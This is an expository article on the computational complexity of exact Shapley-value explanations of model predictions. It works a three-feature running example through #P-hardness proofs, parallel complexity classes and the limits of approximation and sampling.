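# The complexity of exact Shapley-value explanations and when they can be computed in parallel

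## Shapley values of a prediction and how their cost is measured

A machine-learning model takes a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and returns a prediction. A feature attribution explains one prediction by giving each feature a number for its share in the result. The Shapley value is one of the most widely used rules for choosing those numbers. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a way to divide what a group of players earns together. In machine learning, the features correspond to the players and the prediction to the earnings. Lundberg and Lee named explanations of this kind SHAP in 2017, and much of the literature uses that name.

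Applying the rule directly means averaging each feature's effect over every subset of the other features, and each additional feature doubles the number of subsets. Practitioners therefore often estimate the values from a random sample of subsets. Some kinds of model have a fast exact method, but there is strong evidence that others do not. For certain models, the exact computation can be split across processors so well that, in theory, its running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size.

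### The formula and the efficiency property

Number the features 1 to $n$, and write $x$ for the input whose prediction $f(x)$ needs an explanation. A *coalition* $S$ is a set of features that count as present. A *value function* $v$ gives each coalition a number $v(S)$, which stands for the prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\}\setminus\{i\}} \frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr), \qquad s = |S|.$$

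The bracket is the change in value when $i$ joins $S$. The weights can be understood by imagining that the features arrive one at a time in random order. There are $n!$ orders, and in $s!\,(n-s-1)!$ of them the members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then the rest. The weight is therefore the probability that exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the average change in value when $i$ arrives. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) defines $\phi_i$ as this average over orders, while *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the equivalent weighted sum.

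Follow the changes along any single order. They lead from the value of the empty coalition to the value of the full one, and everything in between cancels, so their total does not depend on the order. Averaging over orders leaves that total as it was:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i = v(\{1,\dots,n\}) - v(\emptyset).$$

This is the *efficiency* property. If $v(\emptyset)$ is the model's average prediction, the Shapley values sum to the prediction minus that average. Shapley values have three more properties. Interchangeable features get equal values, a feature whose addition never changes $v$ gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the values for each game. Mohammadi and colleagues recall the classical result that no other rule has all four properties.

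### Three ways to leave a feature out

A model with $n$ inputs needs all $n$ to run, so a value function must specify what replaces the absent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this as often the most consequential modelling choice in the method. Here $x_S$ denotes the present features, $\bar S$ the absent ones and $X$ a random input from the data.

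- The *interventional* value function draws the absent features from their joint distribution and ignores the present ones: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. Some papers call it marginal.
- The *conditional* value function draws them from their distribution given the values of the present ones: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- The *baseline* value function copies them from one fixed reference input $r$: $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$.

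When the features are independent, knowing the present ones changes nothing about the absent ones, and the interventional and conditional value functions agree.

The running example is a model with three features, each 0 or 1, that computes $f = x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$). The input is $(1,1,1)$, where $f = 1$. The features are independent, and each equals 1 with probability 1/2. So $v(S)$ is the fraction of inputs with $f = 1$ among those that have a 1 in every position of $S$.

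| Coalition | Inputs that remain | $f$ is true on | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |
| {1} | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| {2} | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| {3} | 4 | 2 | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $n = 3$ the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for a coalition of one and 1/3 for a coalition of two. Feature 1 can join the empty coalition, {2}, {3} or {2,3}:

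$$\phi_1 = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac38\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right) = \tfrac{11}{24}.$$

Feature 2 can join the empty coalition, {1}, {3} or {1,3}:

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac38\right) + \tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac34\right) + \tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right) + \tfrac13\left(1-1\right) = \tfrac1{12}.$$

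Feature 3 has the same role as feature 2, so $\phi_3 = 1/12$ as well. The three values sum to $15/24 = 5/8$, which is the prediction, $1$, minus the average prediction, $3/8$.

A different value function gives different Shapley values for the same model and input. With the baseline value function and reference $(0,0,0)$, the coalitions {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} have value 1 and all others have value 0. The Shapley values of features 1, 2 and 3 become 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

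The conditional and interventional versions can differ when features are dependent. Suppose $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$ in the data, while $x_3$ stays independent. Under the conditional rule, $x_1 = 1$ implies $x_2 = 1$, so the coalition {1} has value 1. Under the interventional rule, $x_2$ is drawn independently of $x_1$, so {1} has value 3/4. The Shapley values are then 1/4, 1/4 and 0 for the conditional version, and 5/12, 1/24 and 1/24 for the interventional one. Both sets sum to 1/2 because the average prediction is now 1/2. The conditional version gives $x_3$ a value of 0 because $f$ equals $x_1$ on real data. The interventional version gives it a small positive value because it evaluates $f$ on inputs with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, which never occur in the data. Which version is preferable depends on whether the explanation should describe the model's formula or its behaviour on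 the data. Their computational complexity can also differ, and *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) identifies combinations of model and distribution for which the gap is strict.

### What counts as the input

Three features make eight coalitions, thirty make $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion), and a hundred make $2^{100}$ (about $1.27 \times 10^{30}$). A computer that handled a billion coalitions a second would need about one second for thirty features and 40 trillion years for a hundred. These are low estimates, because $v(S)$ is usually itself an average. With binary features, a program that evaluates $f$ separately for every coalition $S$ and every assignment of values to the features outside $S$ makes $3^n$ evaluations, which is 27 in the running example and about $2 \times 10^{14}$ at $n = 30$.

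Some sums with exponentially many terms can be computed quickly, so the length of the Shapley sum does not prove that computing it is hard. For example, suppose each feature $j$ has a number $u_j$, and each subset of features contributes the product of its numbers, with the empty subset contributing 1. The sum of these $2^n$ products equals $(1+u_1)(1+u_2)\cdots(1+u_n)$, which takes only $n$ additions and $n-1$ multiplications to compute. Whether the Shapley sum can also be computed quickly depends on $f$ and on the distribution, so a precise question must specify which functions and distributions are allowed.

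Van den Broeck and colleagues therefore fix a class of functions and a class of distributions. An instance of their problem is one function and one distribution from these classes, with rational parameters, and the task is to output all $n$ Shapley values. They leave the input $x$ out of the instance and fix it at $(1,1,\dots,1)$, because relabelling the values of each feature turns any other input into that one. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, pose a similar problem for models represented as networks of numerical arrays. They measure complexity in terms of the number of features, the number of outputs, the largest number of values a feature can take, and the total number of parameters in the model and the distribution.

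In both cases, complexity is measured against the length of a description, and one function can have descriptions of very different lengths. At one extreme, $f$ can be written as a table with a row for each of its $N = 2^n$ possible inputs. There are then $N$ coalitions, and the value of each is an average over at most $N$ rows, so brute force takes on the order of $N^2$ steps, which is polynomial in the size of the table. Brute force becomes infeasible only when the description is much shorter than the table, as it is for every model with a hundred features that people use.

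Between the table and the shortest formula there is plenty of room. Take $2m$ binary features in pairs and let $f$ be true when every pair contains at least one 1:

$$f = (y_1 \text{ OR } z_1) \text{ AND } (y_2 \text{ OR } z_2) \text{ AND } \cdots \text{ AND } (y_m \text{ OR } z_m).$$

The formula mentions each feature once. A decision tree, which tests one feature at a time and ends each path in a leaf with the answer, needs at least $2^m$ leaves for the same function. This is because the $2^m$ inputs with exactly one 1 in each pair must all end in different leaves. Any two of them differ in some pair, say $y_1 = 1, z_1 = 0$ in one and $y_1 = 0, z_1 = 1$ in the other. If both ended in the same leaf, the path to it could test neither $y_1$ nor $z_1$, so an input with zeros in both places would also reach that leaf and get the wrong answer. With a hundred features, the tree has at least $2^{50}$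 leaves, about $10^{15}$. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the tree is therefore not an efficient way to handle the formula. The input size also depends on the distribution, since $n$ probabilities describe independent binary features, while an arbitrary joint distribution may need $2^n - 1$.

### Polynomial time, counting and oracles

Complexity theory calls an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have such an algorithm. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that can be checked in polynomial time. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given Boolean formula true. Such an input is itself the proof, and evaluating the formula checks it. Nearly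 all researchers believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Its standard member is *model counting*, which means counting the inputs on which a formula or circuit is true; for the running example the answer is 3. A solution exists exactly when the count exceeds zero, so counting also settles the decision problem. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy, as it is for formulas that are an OR of ANDs, such as (NOT $x_1$) OR ((NOT $x_2$) AND (NOT $x_3$)). Such a formula has a solution if at least one of its AND terms is free of contradiction, which a program can check in a single pass. Yet counting the solutions of these formulas is as hard as counting the solutions of formulas that are an AND of ORs.

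The argument for this last claim is a *reduction through an oracle*. A reduction of problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm for A that may call a procedure for B, the oracle, where each call counts as one step. Van den Broeck and colleagues use such reductions throughout and call them Cook reductions. Here A is counting the solutions of an AND of ORs, and B is counting the solutions of an OR of ANDs. The negation of an AND of ORs is an OR of ANDs, so one call to the oracle returns the number of solutions of the negation, and subtracting that from $2^n$ gives the number for the original formula. In the running example, $f$ is an AND of ORs and its negation is the formula in the previous paragraph, which is true on 5 of the 8 inputs, so $f$ is true on $8 - 5 = 3$.

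If B had a polynomial-time algorithm, that algorithm could replace the oracle, and A would have a polynomial-time algorithm too. A reduction from A to B therefore shows that B is hard if A is. A problem is *#P-hard* if every problem in #P reduces to it in this way. A polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem would make P equal to NP, and Marzouk and colleagues note that researchers generally regard #P as significantly harder than NP.

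Shapley values can be fractional or negative, whereas #P contains only counting problems, so researchers usually prove that computing them is "#P-hard" rather than "#P-complete". Hardness applies to a class of models as a whole. A #P-hardness proof for neural networks would rule out, under the usual assumptions, any fast algorithm that works for all of them, but the Shapley values of many individual networks might still be easy to compute.

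### Work, depth and the class NC

Polynomial time is defined for a single processor that performs one operation at a time. The usual theoretical model of parallel computation is the *parallel random access machine*, or PRAM. It has any number of identical processors, which run in step and share a common memory, and each memory access takes one unit of time. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes the model and the alternative rules for what happens when two processors access the same memory cell at once. The *work* of a parallel algorithm is its total number of operations. Its *depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, so the running time can't be less than the depth, however many processors there are.

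Work and depth can differ greatly, as they do when adding $n$ numbers. A single processor needs $n-1$ additions in a row. With enough processors, one can add the numbers in pairs, all pairs at once, then add the results in pairs, and so on until one number remains. Each round halves how many are left, so the depth is $\log_2 n$, rounded up, while the work is still $n-1$ additions. The four terms of $\phi_1$ above were 1/8, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/6; the first round turns them into 5/24 and 1/4, and the second into 11/24. A million numbers take 999,999 additions but only 20 rounds. This method is called *tree reduction* and is unrelated to the reductions between problems in the previous subsection.

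Since $p$ processors perform at most $p$ operations per step, the parallel time is at least the best sequential time divided by $p$. If the processors run operations as they become ready, up to $p$ at a time, they finish in at most about work$/p$ + depth steps. The lower bound is why theorists let the number of processors grow with the problem. If the best sequential algorithm takes $n^3$ steps, a running time of $(\log n)^2$ needs at least $n^3/(\log n)^2$ processors. Greenlaw and colleagues admit that this looks odd, since a real machine has a fixed number of processors, but they argue that memory is fixed too, and studying memory use as a function of problem size has still been fruitful. They consider a parallel algorithm feasible only if it uses at most a polynomial number of processors.

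*NC* is the class of problems that a PRAM with polynomially many processors can solve in polylogarithmic time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of the input length. The exact PRAM rules would probably matter for the finer levels within NC, so these are defined using Boolean circuits whose gates have at most two inputs. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. *Circuits and Parallelism* (Minea, 2019) defines NC$^i$ as the class of problems solved by a uniform family of circuits with polynomial size and depth of order $(\log N)^i$, where $N$ is now the input length. "Uniform" means that one simple program can print the right circuit for each length, which prevents answers from being hard-coded into the circuits. Stephen Cook named NC "Nick's Class" after Nick Pippenger, who had studied circuits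 of this kind.

Checking whether a string contains an odd number of ones is in NC1, by tree reduction. A typical problem in NC2 is finding which pairs of points in a network are connected by a path. The direct links form a matrix of zeros and ones, with each point also linked to itself. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is an OR of ANDs, which takes one layer of gates for the ANDs and a tree of logarithmic depth for the OR. Squaring the matrix covers paths of up to two links, squaring again covers up to four, and about $\log N$ squarings are enough to find every connected pair. Each squaring has depth of about $\log N$, so the total depth is about $\log^2 N$. The result that Shapley values for tensor trains (models stored as a chain of small arrays) are in NC2 also relies on long products of matrices.

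Gates work on single bits, so adding two fractions takes more than one gate, and the depth counted in arithmetic operations may differ from the depth of the corresponding circuit. This difference is harmless for sums of whole numbers, but other operations have to be checked separately. For whole numbers, a circuit of constant depth can replace any three numbers with two that have the same total. Repeating this reduces $n$ numbers to two in about $\log n$ rounds, and one ordinary addition then gives the total.

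Minea places these classes in a chain with two others that limit memory instead of time. L is the class of problems that a machine can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and NL is the same with guessing allowed. The chain runs

$$\mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{NL} \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^2 \subseteq \mathrm{P}.$$

Each inclusion has a short explanation. A program can evaluate a circuit of logarithmic depth by walking down from the output, remembering only its current path. A machine that can guess can also run programs that don't guess. A guessing machine with logarithmic memory has only polynomially many possible states, and it accepts exactly when some path leads from its starting state to an accepting one, which is the network problem above. One processor can build a circuit of polynomial size and evaluate it gate by gate. Nobody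 has shown that any of these inclusions is strict. The classes contain only yes-or-no problems, so a Shapley computation is said to "lie in NC2" when circuits of this size and depth can output the digits of the answer.

Most researchers believe that NC is smaller than P, so that some problems in P cannot be sped up greatly by parallel hardware. The main candidates are the *P-complete* problems, which are the problems in P to which every problem in P reduces using logarithmic memory. The best known is the circuit value problem, which is to compute a circuit's output from its input. The gates can be evaluated in order, but a circuit may be nearly as deep as it is large, and no general way to shorten this sequence is known. If one P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. Greenlaw and colleagues stress that this is only evidence, since no problem in P has been proved impossible to solve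 fast in parallel. A proof that a Shapley computation lies in NC2 therefore shows that it can be done fast in parallel, which a proof that it takes polynomial time does not.

### Brute force on a parallel machine

Enumerating all coalitions has low depth if processors are unlimited and the features are binary and independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The processors can simultaneously evaluate $f$ for every coalition and every way of filling in the missing features. A tree reduction then averages the results to give every $v(S)$ in at most $n$ rounds. After one round of subtractions and one of multiplications by the weights, a second tree reduction adds the $2^{n-1}$ terms for each feature in $n-1$ rounds. Apart from the time for a single evaluation of $f$, the depth is about $2n$, or some 200 rounds for a hundred features.

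The amount of work makes this impractical. For $n = 100$, the first round of that last reduction requires $2^{98}$ simultaneous additions for each feature, or about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Even if all the coalition values were already known, a machine with a million processors, each doing a billion additions a second, would take about 20 million years to add up the terms for one feature.

A depth of $2n$ is also not polylogarithmic in $n$, and two-input gates need at least $n$ rounds to combine $2^n$ numbers. For a model given as a table with $N = 2^n$ rows, however, the same procedure uses fewer than $N^2$ processors and a depth of about $2\log_2 N$. This depth is polylogarithmic in the length of the table, so the procedure meets the requirements for NC. For a formula, a tree or a neural network whose description is only polynomial in $n$, the number of processors is exponential in the input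 length. Polynomially many processors can suffice only if a polynomial-time sequential algorithm also exists, because one processor can simulate them with only a polynomial slowdown. Parallel hardware therefore does not remove the hardness for a class of models with #P-hard Shapley values.

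## Proofs that exact Shapley values are hard to compute

Researchers studied how hard Shapley values are to compute before anyone applied them to predictions. For games too, the difficulty depends on how the game is described. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts* (1994), Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou studied games described by a graph. The players are points, some pairs of points are joined by weighted links, and a coalition earns the total weight of the links between its members. Shapley values are easy to compute for these games. Each game is a sum of one-link games, in which the two endpoints are interchangeable and nobody else contributes, so each endpoint gets half the link's weight. A player's Shapley value is therefore half the total weight of its links. For weighted voting games, however, Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing Shapley values is #P-hard.

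A machine-learning model with $n$ features is a short description of a game with $2^n$ coalitions. For many kinds of model, the hardness proof is only a few lines long, because the number of inputs the model accepts can be computed from the Shapley values of a single prediction.

### Counting models with a Shapley oracle

Take a model $f$ that outputs 0 or 1, and let the features be independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The full coalition then has value $f(x)$. The empty coalition has value $\#f/2^n$, where $\#f$ is the number of inputs on which $f$ is true. Efficiency says that the Shapley values sum to the difference between these two values, so

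$$\#f = 2^n\Bigl(f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^n \phi_i\Bigr).$$

*On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) states this identity as a lemma and uses it to prove that exact computation is #P-hard for the formulas and circuits below. To count the solutions of a formula, a program picks any input $x$, evaluates $f(x)$, gets the $n$ Shapley values from the oracle, and computes the right-hand side. This takes polynomial time if evaluating $f$ once does. The fractions also stay short, because multiplying any $\phi_i$ by $n!\,2^n$ gives a whole number.

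In the running example, the Shapley values at $(1,1,1)$ are 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, which sum to 5/8. Subtracting this sum from $f(1,1,1) = 1$ gives 3/8, the fraction of the 8 inputs on which the formula is true, so it is true on $8 \times 3/8 = 3$ inputs. Any other input gives the same count. For example, at $(0,0,0)$, where $f = 0$, the values are $-5/24$, $-1/12$ and $-1/12$, which sum to $-3/8$, and $8 \times (0 + 3/8)$ is again 3.

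The oracle has to be very accurate for this to work. One additional satisfying input changes the sum of the Shapley values by only $2^{-n}$, which is about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for a hundred features. Rounding gives the right count only if the error in the sum is less than half that amount.

Since the features are independent, the argument applies to both the conditional and the interventional value function. It fails for the baseline value function, where the Shapley values sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, which doesn't involve a count. Conversely, Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that, for independent features, an oracle for the model's average prediction is enough to compute all the Shapley values in polynomial time, so the two problems are equally hard.

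### Formulas and restricted circuits

A *literal* is a feature or its negation. A formula in *disjunctive normal form* (DNF) is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of literals. For example, a list of rules that approves a loan whenever at least one rule applies has this form. A formula in *conjunctive normal form* (CNF) is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of literals. Model counting is #P-hard for both forms, so by the identity above, computing Shapley values is too. Van den Broeck and colleagues point out that counting remains #P-hard even if every term or clause has only two literals and no literal is negated.

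A Boolean circuit is a more compact way to write a formula because several gates can use the same intermediate result. Counting the inputs that make a circuit true is easy if the circuit is both deterministic and decomposable. In a *deterministic* circuit, no input makes two branches of the same OR gate true, so the branches' counts can be added. In a *decomposable* circuit, the branches of an AND gate never share a feature, so their counts can be multiplied. The polynomial-time algorithm for circuits relies on both restrictions, and Arenas and colleagues show that dropping either one makes Shapley values #P-hard to compute.

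Their 2021 proof uses De Morgan's law, which says that $a$ AND $b$ equals NOT((NOT $a$) OR (NOT $b$)). Applying the law to every AND gate of an arbitrary circuit takes linear time and leaves no AND gates, so the new circuit is trivially decomposable. An oracle for decomposable circuits would therefore count the solutions of every circuit. The running example turns into

$$\text{NOT}\bigl((\text{NOT } x_1)\ \text{OR}\ \text{NOT}(x_2 \text{ OR } x_3)\bigr).$$

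The dual form of the law removes all OR gates and so produces a trivially deterministic circuit, here $x_1$ AND NOT((NOT $x_2$) AND (NOT $x_3$)). This circuit is also decomposable, because the original formula mentions each feature only once. When a circuit uses a feature in several places, inputs to the same AND gate generally share that feature, so the circuit is not decomposable.

These circuits meet the definitions only because they contain no gates of the restricted kind, which may look like a trick. The earlier conference version, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2020), in *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits*, does without it. A DNF formula is already decomposable, since a term has no reason to mention a feature twice. For deterministic circuits, the proof starts from 3-CNF formulas, whose clauses have three literals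 each. A clause of this kind is true on seven of the eight settings of its features, so an OR of seven ANDs, one per setting, can replace it. No input satisfies two of the seven, and the formula grows only by a constant factor. The clause $x_2$ OR $x_3$ of the running example needs just three ANDs:

$$(x_2 \text{ AND } x_3)\ \text{OR}\ (x_2 \text{ AND NOT } x_3)\ \text{OR}\ (\text{NOT } x_2 \text{ AND } x_3).$$

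In these constructions, NOT applies only to single features, so the hardness doesn't depend on negating whole subcircuits.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in everyday use, computes a weighted sum of the features and turns it into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the model's average prediction is #P-hard, even when every feature is independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The Shapley values sum to the prediction minus this average (the efficiency property), so computing them is #P-hard as well.

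The proof uses a counting version of number partitioning. The input is a list of whole numbers $k_1, \dots, k_n$ with total $2c$, and the task is to count the subsets that add up to exactly $c$. Let $P$ be that number. The reduction builds the model

$$F(x) = \sigma\Bigl(m\bigl(k_1x_1 + \cdots + k_nx_n - c\bigr) - \tfrac m2\Bigr)$$

with a large constant $m$. Each input selects the subset of numbers whose features equal 1, and flipping every feature selects the complement. The proof looks at these two inputs together:

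- If the subset adds up to $c$, so does its complement. Both inputs give $\sigma(-m/2)$, which is close to 0, so the two predictions add up to almost 0.
- Otherwise one of the two adds up to at least $c+1$ and gives at least $\sigma(m/2)$, which is close to 1. The other adds up to at most $c-1$ and gives almost 0. The two predictions add up to almost 1.

There are $2^{n-1}$ such pairs, and $P/2$ of them are balanced. The average prediction is therefore very close to $(2^n - P)/2^{n+1}$, which means that

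$$P \approx 2^n - 2^{n+1}\,\mathbb{E}[F].$$

When $m$ is about $1.4n + 6$, the total error is small enough that rounding gives $P$ exactly. Although $F$ takes irrational values, which no oracle could output in full, about $n+3$ binary places of the average are enough.

The running example fits this construction with $m = 10$ and the numbers 2, 1 and 1, which give $c = 2$. The model is $\sigma(20x_1 + 10x_2 + 10x_3 - 25)$. It outputs more than 0.99 on the three inputs where $x_1$ AND ($x_2$ OR $x_3$) is true and less than 0.01 on the other five. Its average prediction is 0.37500004, and $8 - 16 \times 0.37500004$ rounds to 2, which is the number of balanced subsets. One contains only the number 2, and the other contains the two 1s.

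The hardness result also holds for every class of models that contains logistic regression. Van den Broeck and colleagues list neural networks with sigmoid activations, for which the problem is already hard with a single unit, and naive Bayes classifiers, whose predictions have the same form as those of logistic regression. For neural networks whose weights and activations are all $+1$ or $-1$, Marzouk and colleagues show that the problem remains hard even when the number of layers is fixed.

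The function $\sigma$ makes the problem hard. On the scale of log-odds, which is the weighted sum before $\sigma$ is applied, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is its weight times the difference between $x_i$ and the feature's average. The odds are a product of one factor per feature, and there is also a fast algorithm for functions of that form. An analyst can therefore avoid the difficulty by explaining the log-odds or odds instead of the probability, though the Shapley values then add up to a different quantity.

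### Tensor networks of arbitrary shape

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A *tensor network* represents one large tensor by several small ones, with links that each join an index of one small tensor to an index of another. To read an entry of the large tensor, one multiplies entries of the small tensors and sums over all values of the linked indices. A tensor train is a tensor network whose links form a chain. Marzouk and colleagues give an exact method for networks of any shape, but they note that networks can be hard to handle when their shape is unrestricted. A reduction from formula counting shows why this is the case for Shapley values.

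A 3-CNF formula can be turned into a network of linked arrays. Each clause becomes an array with three binary indices, one for each of its features. Seven of its eight entries are 1, and the entry for the setting that makes the clause false is 0. If a feature occurs in several clauses, they must all receive the same value for it. A *copy array*, whose entries are 1 where all its indices agree and 0 elsewhere, ensures this. One of its indices stays free to receive the feature, and links connect the others to the clauses. The size of a copy array grows exponentially with its number of indices, but a chain of three-index copy arrays can replace a large one, so the size of the network is proportional to the length of the formula.

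When the free indices are fixed to an input $x$, every combination of linked indices in which a copy array's indices disagree contributes zero to the sum. The single remaining term is the product of the clause entries at $x$, which is 1 if all clauses are true and 0 otherwise, so the network computes the formula. The uniform distribution is also a tensor network, made of $n$ unconnected arrays $(1/2, 1/2)$. A fast algorithm for exact Shapley values on all tensor networks would therefore give the Shapley values of every 3-CNF formula, and from them its number of solutions.

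The running example needs no copy arrays. The clause $x_1$ becomes the array $(0,1)$, and the clause $x_2$ OR $x_3$ becomes a 2-by-2 array with entries 0, 1, 1, 1. Their entries sum to 1 and 3, and the product of these sums is 3, the same count as before. In larger formulas, clauses share features in ways that create loops in the network, and the sum no longer splits into separate factors.

### Approximation within a percentage

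Some problems that are hard to solve exactly are easy to approximate. For example, counting the models of a DNF formula exactly is hard, but Karp, Luby and Madras published a randomized algorithm in 1989 that estimates the count to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues proved that Shapley values do not allow such an approximation.

Their theorem concerns DNF formulas with no negations and at most two features per term, under the uniform distribution. Fix any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. Unless NP = RP, there is no randomized polynomial-time algorithm that takes such a formula, an input and a feature $i$ and returns a number $A$ satisfying

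$$|A - \phi_i| \le \varepsilon\,|\phi_i| \quad\text{with probability at least } \tfrac34.$$

RP is the class of yes-or-no problems with a polynomial-time randomized algorithm that never accepts a "no" case and accepts every "yes" case with probability at least 1/2. Most researchers believe that RP is smaller than NP. The theorem holds even for $\varepsilon = 0.99$, so even an estimate that may be off by 99% of the true value is hard to compute.

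When negations are allowed, the proof is short. An algorithm with a relative error bound must return exactly 0 if $\phi_i = 0$ and a nonzero value otherwise, so it could test whether a Shapley value is zero. Given a DNF formula $g$, add a new feature $y$ and consider the formula $g$ OR $y$ at an input with $y = 1$. Every coalition that contains $y$ has value 1, the maximum, so adding $y$ never lowers a coalition's value. The Shapley value of $y$ is 0 exactly when $g$ is true on all inputs, because if $g$ is false on some input, the empty coalition has a value below 1 and the Shapley value of $y$ is positive. A test for zero would therefore decide whether $g$ is always true, or equivalently whether its negation, a CNF formula, has no solution. For example, if $g$ is the negation of the running example, it is false on three inputs, and the Shapley value of $y$ at $(1,1,1,1)$ is 67/192.

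A formula without negations is false when all features are 0, so this test becomes trivial and proving the full theorem requires another idea. Arenas and colleagues start from a graph with $n$ points and take one feature per point. Their formula is the OR of the terms $a$ AND $b$ for all pairs of points $a$ and $b$ that are not linked. An input selects a set of points, and the formula is false exactly when the set is a *clique*, meaning that all its points are linked to one another. They then add a new feature $y$ as before, and its Shapley value is a weighted count of cliques.

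It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that have a clique of $m$ points from graphs whose cliques all have at most $m/3$ points. Replacing each point with $n^2$ linked copies turns this gap in clique size into a gap in the number of cliques. Each clique of $k$ points then corresponds to $(2^{n^2}-1)^k$ cliques in the new graph, so the largest cliques account for most of the count. The Shapley values in the two cases differ by a factor of at least $2^{mn^2/3-n}/(n^3+1)$, so for large $n$ any estimate within a fixed percentage of the true value would tell the cases apart.

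The contrast with model counting arises because the Shapley value of $y$ depends on the inputs where the formula is false. A DNF formula with a two-feature term is true on at least a quarter of all inputs, so random sampling quickly estimates the number of satisfying inputs to within 1%. But the formula may be false on only a tiny fraction of the $2^n$ inputs, in which case that estimate gives very little information about how many false inputs there are.

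Ranking features by Shapley value is also hard. For DNF formulas without negations and with at most three features per term, Arenas and colleagues show that no polynomial-time randomized algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the larger value, again unless NP = RP. They compare an unknown clique count with the clique counts of graphs whose counts have a simple formula. Correct answers to these comparisons would confine the unknown count to an interval narrow enough to give a relative approximation, which the previous theorem rules out.

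### Why sampling still works

In 2009 Castro, Gómez and Tejada proposed estimating Shapley values from random orders of the players. For a prediction with independent features, each sample consists of a random order and a random input $X$. The features that precede $i$ take their values from $x$, and those after $i$ take theirs from $X$. The value of $f$ with feature $i$ set to $x_i$, minus its value with feature $i$ set to $X_i$, has expected value $\phi_i$.

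If $f$ lies between 0 and 1, each difference lies between $-1$ and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, then says that

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

samples give an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this is about 74,000 samples per feature, whether the model has ten features or ten thousand. The bound also holds for the DNF formulas of the previous subsection.

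The two results are compatible because sampling bounds the absolute error, while the theorem is about relative error. Consider the OR of 100 features at the input where all are 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is $1 - 2^{-100}$. All features are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of $2^{-100}/100$, or about $8 \times 10^{-33}$. A sampler will almost certainly return 0, which has a tiny absolute error but a relative error of 100%. A relative error of $\varepsilon$ corresponds to an absolute error of $\varepsilon|\phi_i|$, so the sample size given by Hoeffding's inequality grows as $1/\phi_i^2$. Sampling doesn't conflict with the #P-hardness proofs either, since recovering a count requires an absolute error that shrinks exponentially with $n$.

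The hardness theorems matter for claims that need exact values, such as that a protected attribute has a Shapley value of precisely zero, or that one of two nearly equal features ranks above the other. More samples narrow the margin of error for these claims but can't remove it. The theorems are no obstacle to telling whether income contributed 0.3 or 0.1 to a loan decision.

### Hard classes with easy members

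All these proofs concern the worst case in a class, and individual members can be easy. For example, the OR of 100 features is a DNF formula, and symmetry gave its Shapley values in one line. The reductions build hard instances from partition problems and graphs, and they don't show how often training produces similar instances.

The hardness proof for logistic regression relies on number partitioning, which is hard only when the numbers are very large, with more digits as $n$ grows. If they are small, a program can go through the features one by one and keep a table of the probability of each partial sum. Suppose a model has 100 independent binary features and weights between $-10$ and 10, rounded to three decimals. The weighted sum can then take at most 1,000,001 values, and computing the average prediction takes about 100 million table updates. By the equivalence that Van den Broeck and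 colleagues proved, the Shapley values can be computed from polynomially many such averages. The hardness theorem is still correct, but it applies to weights of unlimited precision.

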